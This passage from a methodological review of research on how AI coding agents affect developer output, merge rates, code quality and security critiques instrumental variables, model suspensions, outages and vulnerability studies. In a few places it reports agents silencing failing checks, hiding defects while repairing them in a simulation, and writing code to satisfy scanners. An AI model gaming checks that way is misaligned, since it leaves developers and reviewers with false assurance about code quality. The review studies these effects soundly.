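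In the endorsed languages, projects added 17.7% more lines of code and received 4.3% more pull requests. The number of commits added to pull requests after submission rose by 2.4%, adjusted for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of lower initial quality, although stricter reviewers would also increase the number of these commits.

Xu and colleagues find that core developers, the quarter of contributors with the most commits before the preview, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. They conclude that Copilot helps less experienced people submit more code, which experts then have to check.

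But the same pattern can appear without Copilot when researchers sort people by past activity. Suppose two developers average 10 commits a month over the long run, but in the first year one happens to make 15 a month and the other makes 5. If both return to 10, the "core" developer's commits fall by a third and the other's double. A good comparison would subtract the change among equally active developers in the other languages. The paper's equations for core developers have no term for that change, so the estimated effect of Copilot may include an ordinary return to the average.

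The amounts also don't fit the explanation very well. By the paper's calculation, each core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits, but ten reviews are unlikely to take as much time as 164 commits. The rise in reviews is harder to explain as a return to the average than the fall in commits, but it is small. One passage reports that core developers' commits fell by 42.9% relative to other contributors, but the coefficient of −0.357 implies a fall of 30%.

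### Past values as instruments

When no outside event affects AI use, researchers sometimes look for instruments in a project's own history. He et al. did this in their study of Cursor to test whether complex code slows later work. After projects adopted Cursor, complexity rose and the gain in lines added faded, so the added complexity might have caused the gain to fade.

A plain regression could make code complexity appear to slow a team down even if it had no effect. Suppose a team finishes a big feature in March and returns to its normal pace in April. Complexity rises in March because the team wrote more code, and lines added fall in April because the feature is finished.

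To deal with this, He and colleagues used the Arellano–Bond estimator, a form of the generalised method of moments. In simplified form, their model is:

Lᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = αᵢ + βₜ + ρLᵢₜ + γCᵢₜ + δDᵢₜ + θSᵢₜ + εᵢ,ₜ₊₁

L, C and S are the logarithms of lines added, complexity and codebase size. D is 1 once the project has adopted Cursor. The estimator first subtracts each month's equation from the next, which removes the project's intercept αᵢ. The change in complexity remains on the right-hand side and still reflects March's burst of work, so the estimator uses complexity from two and three months earlier as instruments for that change. An unexpected burst in March can't have affected January's complexity.

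The estimate of γ is −0.718. Because both variables are logarithms, doubling complexity multiplies the next month's lines added by 2^(−0.718) = 0.61, a fall of about 39%. The 95% interval runs from about 31% to 47%. For static-analysis warnings, the coefficient is −0.588, so doubling the warnings is associated with about 33% fewer lines added. The paper's text gives falls of 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from its coefficients.

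These figures hold the size of the codebase fixed, so they describe code that becomes twice as complex without getting longer. For the 41.6% rise in complexity that He and colleagues attribute to Cursor, the formula gives 22% fewer lines the next month, which could explain only part of the slowdown. The same model estimates that adopting Cursor multiplies lines added by 2.8, and complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel that out. He and colleagues accept that growing complexity alone probably does not explain why the gain disappeared.

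The estimate of 2.8 is far above the average gain of 28.6% in the main analysis. After the subtraction, the Cursor variable is nonzero only in the month of adoption, so the coefficient probably reflects the initial burst of activity more than activity in later months.

For past complexity to be a valid instrument, it must be unrelated to the unexpected part of later output. Plans that last several months can violate this condition. If a team spends the winter building a product and stops in April as planned, complexity in January is high for the same reason that output falls in April. The instrument must also predict the change in complexity. A codebase's total complexity often changes slowly, so its level in January may be a poor predictor of its change in March.

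The paper reports two tests, and its models pass both. The Sargan test checks whether different instruments give similar estimates, but complexity in January and complexity in February could be invalid for the same reason. The other test checks for shocks that persist from month to month, which would make past values invalid as instruments, but it can miss a pattern that affects only some projects. Neither test measures whether the instruments are weak. The results are therefore consistent with complex code slowing projects down, but that conclusion requires stronger assumptions than one based on random access.

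### Judging other candidates

*Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (Furia and Torkar, 2025) recommends looking for missing variables before running a study, using a causal model of which variables affect which. Such a model also helps check instruments. Anything that affects both the instrument and output violates independence, and any route from the instrument to output that bypasses AI use violates exclusion.

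Peer adoption predicted use well at Microsoft, but as an instrument it can be related to an engineer's output in ways other than through her own use. Her colleagues share her managers, products and deadlines, and any of these can raise both their AI use and her output. Their agents may also produce pull requests that she has to review, which affects her output even if she never uses an agent herself. Using adoption in another office of the same company would reduce the review problem, but shocks that affect the whole company could still bias the estimate.

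Prices are more promising if they differ for reasons unrelated to the work. A price change that reaches everyone on the same day has no comparison group, and it may coincide with a new model. A student discount changes use, but students differ from other developers in many ways. The free offer to maintainers avoids these problems near its cut-off, but it raised use by only six points. For agents priced by the amount of work they do, price may affect how heavily people use them more than whether they use them. A yes-or-no measure of use would then miss much of the effect of price on use.

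Staged rollouts are the most practical option for many companies. If managers choose the order, the first teams are likely to be the keenest or the least busy, so the independence assumption fails. A random order solves this, but the gap between groups has to be long enough for people to learn the tool and finish some work. Assigning whole teams helps, because otherwise people without access may review their teammates' extra code. Training should either reach everyone at the same time or come with access, in which case the study should state that it measures their combined effect.

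If all developers already have access, a company can send reminders to a random half of them. Microsoft's experience in 2023 suggests that this can change use a lot when few people have tried the tool. Reminders will work less well once most developers use agents every day, because few are left to persuade. A ban or suspension can still change use at that point.

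## Sudden loss of access to a model

Developers often start using an agent around a burst of work, which can bias estimates of the agent's effect. A government ban or server outage avoids this problem because developers do not choose when it happens.

If access later returns, the same people provide a second test. Suppose a model raises its users' merge rate by 3 points. Relative to a comparison group, their merge rate should rise by 3 points when the model arrives, fall by 3 when it disappears and rise by 3 again when it returns. A busy spell that began around the model's arrival could explain the first change, but to explain all three it would also have to stop and restart when access did. People still choose whether to use the model, so the result applies to its users and not to developers in general.

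### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's safeguards, an event unrelated to users' workloads. Other Claude models stayed available, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

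Hua used these 19 days to ask whether a model with higher benchmark scores gets more work accepted. Most Fable 5 users fell back on Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software tasks, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The treated group is 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in its first three days. The comparison group is 8,908 developers who named Opus 4.8 and never visibly used Fable 5. Hua sorted their pull requests into four phases, leaving out the days just after each switch because code submitted then might have come from the previous model.

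| Phase | Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of treated group's pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | May 26 to June 9 | not yet released | none |
| P1 | June 9 to 12 | available | 82.3% |
| P2 | June 15 to 30 | suspended | 0.9% |
| P3 | July 2 to 15 | available again | 26.9% |

The regression is:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0ᵢₜ + β₁P1ᵢₜ + β₃P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is 1 if a pull request that developer i opened on day t merged within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The terms α and γ are the developer and day intercepts. P0, P1 and P3 equal 1 for the treated group's pull requests in the corresponding phases. The suspension is the baseline, so it has no term. The effect of access is the average of the coefficients for the two phases with Fable 5, (β₁ + β₃) / 2.

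Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The coefficient β₀ is a placebo test, because nobody had Fable 5 before its release or during the suspension. It is −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), so relative to the comparison group, the treated group's merge rate was somewhat higher during the suspension than before the release. The interval includes zero, but a drift of 2.6 points would be larger than the estimated effect of access.

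The suspension helps separate such a drift from an effect of the model. Hua's figures imply that β₁ is about 0.7 and β₃ about 2.2. A study that ended on June 12 would have compared P1 with P0 and estimated a gain of 0.7 + 2.6 = 3.3 points. Most of that gain remained after Fable 5 became unavailable, so the model probably did not cause that part, although all these estimates are imprecise. A steady drift largely cancels out when researchers average a phase before the suspension with one after it. When Hua allowed for a linear trend in the treated group, the estimated effect was 1.6 points (−1.0 to +4.3).

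The number of pull requests is a more dramatic example. The treated group opened 9,202 in the three days of P1, nearly ten per developer per day, up from an average of 4.8 before the release. But developers entered the group only by opening a pull request during those three days, all of them weekdays, so the sample favours people who were busy then. Their average fell to 5.0 during the suspension and rose only to 5.2 once the model returned, although fewer of them were using it by then. These counts have no good comparison group, because the comparison developers' output fell steadily throughout the study, which Hua attributes to how the study sampled them.

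Former Fable 5 users may also have crowded onto Opus 4.8 and slowed it down. Hua points out that the slowdown would affect both groups, so the daily intercepts remove it. The estimate therefore leaves out any harm the suspension did to everyone.

### From access to use

In the two phases with access, developers used Fable 5 for an average of (82.3 + 26.9) / 2 = 54.6% of their pull requests, 53.7 points more than during the suspension. Treating access as an instrument for use gives an estimated effect of 1.4 / 0.537 = 2.6 points for pull requests that used Fable 5. Hua reports 2.7 (−2.6 to +8.0), and the difference comes from rounding.

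Most of the uncertainty comes from the return of access. Using P1 alone, the effect per pull request is 0.8 points (−4.6 to +6.2). Using P3 alone, it is 8.5 points (−6.3 to +23.4). The second interval is wider because use recovered to only 26.9%, which makes access a weaker instrument.

The product that returned was also slightly different. Anthropic had added a safety classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Until July 7, most subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, so developers may have saved it for particular tasks. P3 is therefore not an exact repeat of P1.

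### What a merge can show

The merge rate was subject to a ceiling effect. During the suspension, 91.8% of all the treated group's pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 8.2 points. The estimates look less negligible against that limit, because a gain of 1.4 points would cut the share of pull requests not merged within a week by about a sixth, and a gain of 4.3 points would cut it by about half.

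A merge is also weak evidence that anyone else approved of the code. Hua checked 2,019 pull requests and found that authors merged 95% of them themselves and 90% had no approval from another account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. In this sample, a merge mostly shows that the author considered the work finished.

The merge rate can miss the benefits of a better model. If a developer fixes a bug in two hours with Opus 4.8 or one hour with Fable 5, and merges the fix either way, her merge rate is 100% with both models even though Fable 5 doubled her speed. The merge rate would also miss a benefit if she used Fable 5 to attempt harder tasks. Among developers who used both models, pull requests naming Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines, but the interval runs from −9% to +48%, which is too wide to show whether the tasks were larger.

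About three-quarters of pull requests merged within an hour, so that share could have risen or fallen, but the estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was 0.0 percentage points (−5.8 to +5.8). This is evidence against a large effect on how quickly authors accepted the finished code, but it does not measure how long they spent writing it. Only 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests were reverted, too few to be informative.

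The treated group had also used Fable 5 for at most three days before losing it, so they had little time to learn its strengths or reorganise their work around it. Because they still had another strong model, a small effect here is compatible with a large benefit from having AI at all. Hua suggests that the older model could already handle most of the tasks that developers give to agents. The data are consistent with that explanation, but also with Fable 5 saving time without changing what people merged.

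### How much data supports the estimate

The 297 treated developers provide weaker evidence than they seem to. During the suspension, 253 of them opened pull requests, but only 84 opened any that credited Claude. The share of their pull requests that credited Claude fell from 16.5% in P1 to 6.7% during the suspension, then rose to 8.1%. The suspension therefore changed which pull requests entered the study, as well as which model wrote them.

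To address this, Hua repeated the analysis on all of the developers' pull requests, including those that did not credit Claude. The effect was 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But only 14% of these pull requests named Fable 5 in P1 and 2% in P3, an average of 8%. If Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3 points wherever it was used, the overall rate would rise by about 0.2 points, so this check cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none.

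The main analysis weights every pull request equally, so a few very active developers can dominate it. In P3, one developer's custom footer, which credited Claude without naming a model, appeared on about 28% of the treated group's pull requests in the main analysis, slightly more than the share that named Fable 5. Counting at most 20 pull requests per developer raises the estimate to 3.6 points (−1.1 to +8.3), and weighting all developers equally gives 3.7 (−5.5 to +12.9). The gain for a typical developer may therefore be larger than the main estimate. Of the 18 versions of the analysis, only the one that uses all pull requests and weights developers equally is statistically significant, at 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). With that many versions, one such result could easily be chance.

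Together, these results make a large short-term effect on the merge rate unlikely, but they do not establish the broader claim in the paper's title that higher-scoring models did not get more work done.

### Five model upgrades

Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched to a newer model during five upgrades in 2026, including the move from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Between the week before the switch and the week after, the merge rate of each developer's pull requests changed by an average of −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). The estimate was negative for all five upgrades but not statistically significant for any one of them. Merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch (−4.9% to +10.2%), so the study can't rule out a useful gain.

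This evidence is more precise than the evidence from the suspension, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect because people chose when to switch. Their work also changed, with the share of pull requests in their own repositories rising from 64.3% to 74.5%. The merge rate was already about 95% before the upgrade, so it had even less room to rise, and one week is a short time to learn a new model. Still, the lack of a jump is consistent with the result at the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, where AI users gained no more than non-users after a major model release.

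A raw comparison of the two models' merge rates would have been misleading, because much of the gap came from who used each model and where. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, a statistically significant lead for the model with the lower benchmark score. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points (−1.7 to +3.5).

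### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An earlier interruption let researchers compare having a chatbot with losing it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later. The results are mainly of historical interest because the ban predated coding agents, when developers had to copy code between the chatbot and their editor.

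The first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared within weeks and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub. They published a release on about 2.4% of days, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1 point. The fall could have been anywhere from about 9% to 91%. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly.

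*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) is a larger study that replaced an earlier version and reached a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period and reached a conclusion that differs from both.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
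| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | four workdays before the ban and four after it began | eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Outcome | whether a user produced any output that day | weekly total of commits, pull requests and new repositories |
| Effect of ban, all users | +2.7% (n.s.) | −6.4% |
| Effect of ban, less experienced users | +8.3% (p < 0.10) | −15.2% |

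Chance and differences in measurement could explain much of the disagreement about users as a whole. In the first week of the ban, the only week both studies cover, the intervals overlap slightly, running from about −14% to −1% in Bonabi and colleagues' study and from about −4% to +9% in Kreitmeir and Raschky's. The outcomes also differ. A developer who drops from ten commits a day to two, for example, has cut her output by 80% but is still active every day.

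The opposite results for beginners are harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky count the newer half of accounts as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues use the newest quarter. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. But the rise they find in beginners' output is not statistically significant at the 5% level after they correct for testing many outcomes. The rise in the share of beginners' pull requests that were accepted remains significant. That share averages only 2.6%, apparently because days without a pull request count as zero. It would then rise when people submit pull requests on more days, even if the work is no better.

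The longer study has the advantage of covering the end of the ban. Output returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was available again, as expected if the ban caused the fall. The size of the fall is less certain, because Italian output had already slipped relative to the comparison group in the first half of the eight weeks before the ban. Averaging the weekly estimates and using only the last four weeks before the ban as a baseline gives a fall of about 4% instead of 6.4%. Beginners' output did not fully recover after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this as lasting disruption, but it could also mean that Italian beginners were falling behind for another reason.

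Their conclusion that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing (reviews, issues and discussions) by 9.6% fails the same test. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban. The 9.6% compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access in both periods, so something other than access may have caused the rise.

### Getting around the ban

Italians could evade the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control methods to compare Italy with other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of VPN searches rose by 52 points more than expected. Use of Tor bridges, which help people reach blocked sites anonymously, was about 9% higher over the week.

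When people evade the ban, the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT shrinks, much as hidden AI use shrinks estimates in studies of adoption. But setting up a workaround takes time, which can lower output for a day or two even among people who gain nothing from ChatGPT. Neither team knew who had used ChatGPT before or during the ban, so neither could rescale its results as Hua did.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion mattered little because the effect was similar in the first week, when they expect few people had a VPN. The surge in searches on the first working day makes that argument doubtful. They also found similar falls in projects whose languages GitHub Copilot supported (5.2%) and in those it did not (8.5%), and concluded that few people had switched to Copilot. However, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out considerable switching.

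del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that natural experiments generally show smaller productivity gains from AI than randomised trials, and they attribute this to the difficulty of integrating AI into real work. Evasion and hidden use would produce the same pattern even if the tools helped equally in both settings.

### Outages

Service outages offer many short interruptions instead of one long one. So far, researchers have used them mainly to study finance. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used outages to study hedge funds' returns. Outages are easy to date, and *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He) took 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI's incident reports.

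The same method could work for coding agents, since commits and telemetry have exact timestamps. Researchers would need to compare each outage with the same hours in other weeks, because heavy demand can cause outages and developers may be unusually busy at those times. Using repeated outages would also help average out coincidences, which isn't possible with a single suspension.

An outage of a few hours measures disruption, which can be much larger or smaller than the tool's long-run value. Suppose a developer completes eight pull requests in an eight-hour day with an agent and would complete six if she had never had one, so the agent raises her long-run output by a third. One day the agent fails for two hours. She answers email while she waits, then works late and still completes eight. Her output falls by 100% during the outage but doesn't change over the day.

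A short outage can understate or overstate the long-run effect of coding agents because people adapt. For a few hours, a developer can postpone the tasks that need an agent and review code instead. If she can't postpone them, she may struggle more than someone who never had an agent, because she has to finish code she didn't write. Over several months without an agent, she would relearn old habits or choose different projects, and her employer might hire more people. Stock traders have less chance to catch up after an outage, since news loses its value within hours. Outages are therefore more useful for studying trading than for studying how much software a team produces in a year.

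## What can be learned about security and reliability

Causal studies of coding agents that examine quality mostly count static-analysis warnings, which rose by about 30% after projects adopted Cursor and by about 18% in Agarwal and colleagues' study of autonomous agents. These warnings are only indirect evidence about security breaches or outages. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the quality of agents' extra output the pressing open question and note that the field has no agreed measures of it.

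### From warnings to outages

Security and reliability cover at least seven outcomes, which appear in different records and after different delays. AI can change both how often each outcome happens and how often someone notices it.

| Outcome | Where it appears | Usual delay | How AI may change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-analysis warning | Scanner output | None | Agents that see the output can write code to satisfy the scanner |
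| Confirmed vulnerability | Public advisory, often with a number in the CVE catalogue | Months or years | AI helps people find flaws, including old ones |
| Leaked credential | Scan of commits for passwords and keys | Minutes, though misuse may come later | New AI services issue keys that scanners must learn to recognise |
| Revert | Project history | Days or weeks | Busy reviewers notice less, or agents patch a fault instead of undoing the change |
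| Later bug fix | Commit messages and issues | Days to months | Agents fix bugs that people would have left alone |
| Failed deployment | Release logs | Minutes or days | Agents may silence a failing check |
| Outage | Monitoring and incident reports | Hours to years after the faulty change | Better monitoring catches short outages |

For every row, the record contains only part of what happened:

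recorded events = actual events × share detected

Suppose a project has ten vulnerabilities and its maintainers find three a year. If an agent helps them find six, recorded vulnerabilities double although the code is no worse. The number recorded can also stay flat while the code gets worse, if faults double but reviewers catch half the share they used to. The flat revert rate that He and colleagues found at the company with the doubling target could hide such a change.

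Agents also help fix vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for traces of them in the history behind GitHub's security advisories, and warns that finding an agent in a repository does not prove that it wrote a particular fix. It also does not prove that the agent wrote the flaw.

Scanners are also a less reliable measure of security when agents can read their output. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 prompts and then repair them. Two scanners counted the weaknesses before and after. When the models saw only another model's review and some security guidance, the count fell by 42%. When they also saw the scanners' findings, it fell by 57%. Some of the extra improvement is probably real, but the same scanners supplied the hints and measured the result, so the count can't show how many weaknesses remain that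 neither scanner recognises. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs also introduced a new type of finding.

### Totals, rates and exposure

Suppose a project has 100 warnings in 50,000 lines of code before adopting an agent and 130 warnings in 65,000 lines afterward. The total has risen by 30%, but the rate is still two per thousand lines. The total matters to whoever has to deal with the warnings, and to an attacker if some of them are exploitable. The rate is more useful for judging whether the code is worse line for line. A product manager might instead want the number of warnings per finished feature, which neither figure gives.

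The two figures are linked:

change in total = change in code size × change in rate

Here that is 1.30 × 1.00 = 1.30. If the agent caused the extra 15,000 lines, it also caused the extra 30 warnings. A regression that adjusts for lines of code compares the project with one of equal size and shows no effect, because the adjustment removes the part of the effect that comes from faster coding. The adjusted result is a sensible estimate of whether the code got worse, but a bad one of how adoption changed the project's exposure.

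An average over the whole codebase can also hide how bad the new code is. If the 15,000 new lines had contained 60 warnings instead of 30, their warning rate would have been twice that of the old code. But the project would have had 160 warnings in 65,000 lines, or about 2.5 per thousand, which is only 23% above the old rate.

Teams usually report the change-failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure or need an urgent fix. When teams deploy more often, this rate can fall even if the number of failed deployments does not. In one scenario of Alenezi's simulation, the rate improved mainly because teams released their work in smaller pieces, with 6.7 changes per deployment instead of 10.7. The number of failed deployments barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.81 a week. In a simulated team with strong engineering practices, agents left the rate about the same, but failed deployments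 rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week. One reason was that agents repairing a failed check sometimes hid the defect. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same arithmetic applies to any real team that starts to deploy more often.

### A scan of 7,703 files

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They kept 7,117 after removing files where the words were not in a comment. The scanner CodeQL found at least one recognised type of security weakness in 861 of these, or 12.1%. The share was 16% to 19% for Python and about 9% for JavaScript.

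The study has no human-written files for comparison, so the 12.1% rate could be higher or lower than the rate for human-written code. It also predates coding agents, and over 90% of the files have comments crediting ChatGPT. Developers who write such comments may be students or beginners, as Schreiber and Tippe acknowledge. AI also may not have written the faulty lines. The study treats the AI-written part as starting at the comment, but the median distance from the comment to the first security-relevant finding was 43 lines, and a person could have written many of those lines.

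Which tool did better depends on how the weakness rate is calculated. The paper reports one weakness per 1,739 lines for Copilot's Python and one per 399 for ChatGPT's, and concludes that Copilot did better. But dividing the paper's total lines by its total weaknesses gives one per 163 lines or so for Copilot and about one per 229 for ChatGPT, which puts ChatGPT ahead. The published figures may be averages of each file's lines per weakness, in which case a few long files with a single weakness could dominate them.

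### Ninety days after a merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a follow-up study, does include a human comparison. It covers 37,623 pull requests from the AIDev dataset, 33,596 opened by five agents and 4,027 by people. Kraishan scanned the lines added in 8,933 of the 37,623 pull requests for risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, and followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days.

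| | Pull requests with a risky pattern | Reverts within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Codex | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1.6% | 11.4% |
| Devin | not significantly different per line | 14.5% |
| Claude Code | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Across all the agents, 2.9% of pull requests contained a risky pattern. Only Codex and Devin had revert rates significantly different from people's. The gap between those two agents is larger than the gap between agents and people, so a single figure for "AI code" would hide most of the variation.

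The evidence lacks a comparison between agents and people doing the same task in the same project. The human pull requests come from 810 repositories, where agents opened 9,750 pull requests. The revert analysis includes 17,756 pull requests from Codex alone, so many of them must come from projects with no human baseline. Kraishan also notes that people may give agents small, well-specified jobs.

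The revert measure is also loose. According to the paper, it counts any revert-style commit that touches the pull request's most-changed file, so it can include reverts of someone else's work. This may be why the rate for people is as high as 11.5%. The rate in Hua's data on Claude models was about 0.3%. A measure this loose also makes authors look more reliable if they work in files that rarely change.

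Kraishan finds far less follow-up work for Claude Code than for people, almost entirely because the measure divides the number of later commits to the file by the size of the pull request. The median is 0.5 commits per hundred changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people.

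Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people and traced later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or somewhat less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant. Comparing equal numbers of pull requests does not account for any differences in the tasks, and the data include only bugs that were later fixed.

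*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' "silent" pull requests, which maintainers accept or reject without discussion, and found that 98.53% did not change the number of vulnerabilities in the project. This is a net count, so a pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another would also count as unchanged.

### Following each line of code

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) is the most careful public study of later fixes. It tracks individual lines of code in 182 projects with sustained agent activity between May 2025 and May 2026, recording when each new line was merged, whether a later commit changed or deleted it, and what that commit was for.

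By the end of the study, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of people's lines were still unchanged, but the agents' lines were younger on average, so there was less time for them to be changed. Xia and Miller therefore used a survival model, which compares lines of the same age, to estimate a hazard ratio, the rate at which agents' lines get changed divided by the rate for people's lines. They compared lines within the same project and adjusted for file type.

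The ratio for changes of all kinds was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), which shows no clear difference between agents' and people's lines. The ratio for bug fixes was 1.51 (1.06 to 2.16). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The ratios for security fixes (1.20) and reverts (1.42) were also above one, but both intervals were wide and included one. Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security findings per line of source code than people's, and 51% more of the most severe kind.

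This is decent evidence that, within these projects, agents' code attracted more repairs. But the study does not compare the same task done with and without an agent. New features probably need more fixes than routine upkeep, and file type captures only part of that difference. Bugs in agents' code may also be found more often, since agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. A developer who asks an agent to check its own recent work will fix small bugs that might have gone unnoticed in older code. The lines attributed to humans may also include AI code without a signature, which would shrink the measured gap.

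Xia and Miller also asked whether projects do more repair work as agents' share of the code grows. When that share was ten percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were 8% higher. The one-month lag rules out simple reverse causation within the month, but the model has no separate intercept for each month. Agents' share tends to rise over time, so anything else that increased repair work during 2025 and 2026 could produce the same association.

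The hazard ratio for all changes, not only repairs, varied widely between projects. It was about 6% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. Skipping review may let through more code that needs changing later, but teams that skip it may also differ in other ways. The six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

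### Production code at Google

Public projects seldom show whether a person or an AI wrote a given line. Google's editing tools record this, and *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses those records instead of guessing from signatures. The data cover 3.52 million changes over a year, with detailed quality analysis for C++.

AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones and had about 1.3 times as many findings from sanitizers, which check a running program for memory errors and similar faults. Reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before the code could be merged. Yet AI-written changes were reverted only about 0.9 times as often. Tran and colleagues conclude that tests and reviewers catch most serious errors early, and that the lasting burden is on maintenance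 and computing resources.

The comparison is weaker than the data behind it because AI-written changes were larger. Their median length was 89 lines, against 33 for human-written changes, so each had more chances to break something. The paper describes comparing changes of similar size in its methods, but presents these particular ratios as unadjusted. Warnings per thousand lines do account for size, and AI-written code had slightly fewer for correctness and safety (0.94 times the human rate) and more for inefficiency (1.23 times).

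The human group also changed during the year. Mostly human-written changes fell from 72% to 40% of C++ changes, and what people still write by hand may be the hardest work or the most trivial. The AI group mixes autocomplete with agents. The study doesn't measure outages, so it can't show whether the faults that got through were more harmful.

### Leaked credentials and failed deployments

The best-known figure on leaked credentials comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets such as passwords and keys. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public GitHub commits. The company cautions against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, because developers decide what to commit.

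Larger commits have more code in which a key could appear, and projects that have just connected to an AI service have more keys to leak. In Kraishan's data, risky credential patterns appeared in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, 2.2% of people's, and 0.5% of Codex's and Cursor's. Claude Code's pull requests were nearly ten times as long as people's, which could help explain their higher rate. A better comparison would use the same developers, in projects of the same age with the same outside services, and count leaks per line as well as per commit.

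Not every detected secret is usable. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a count in which 2,117 of 24,008 secrets were valid, all found in configuration files that connect AI systems to other tools. But *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites research finding that many leaked secrets keep working long after the commit, so a leak can do harm well after a study has ended.

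Evidence on deployments comes mainly from surveys and vendors. According to LeadDev, the 2024 report by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found higher change-failure rates in teams that used much more AI. *AI's impact on quality*, which uses data from DX, a company that measures developer productivity, found rates 0.11% lower on average with AI, with large variation between companies. Neither result shows how often the same teams' deployments would have failed without AI. The analytics firm Uplevel compared about 350 Copilot users with other developers and reported a 41% rise in detected bugs, according to IT Brew's *Why AI coding assistants might not help devs much* (2024), but more attentive reviewing would also increase the number of bugs detected.

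### The missing causal studies

A search of the software engineering and economics literature found no study that uses difference-in-differences, synthetic control, instrumental variables or a sudden change in access to estimate how AI coding tools affect confirmed vulnerabilities, leaked credentials, outages or change-failure rates. Existing causal studies measure only earlier signs of trouble, such as warnings, failed builds and reported bugs. The large study by Demirer and colleagues does not measure security or incidents.

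Part of the reason is that security and reliability failures are rare and the records are private. Companies know when their services fail but have little reason to publish that information. Public projects publish security advisories, but months or years after someone wrote the faulty code. By then, many of the comparison projects have adopted agents too.

Laboratory experiments can test mechanisms in the meantime. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tests whether agents copy insecure patterns from the files they read, using 96 tasks in artificial repositories and a second set in real C and C++ projects. If they do, each flaw can be copied into new code, and the damage may grow over time. How often this happens in ordinary work depends on what the code already contains and who reviews the result.

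### What a list of failures can't show

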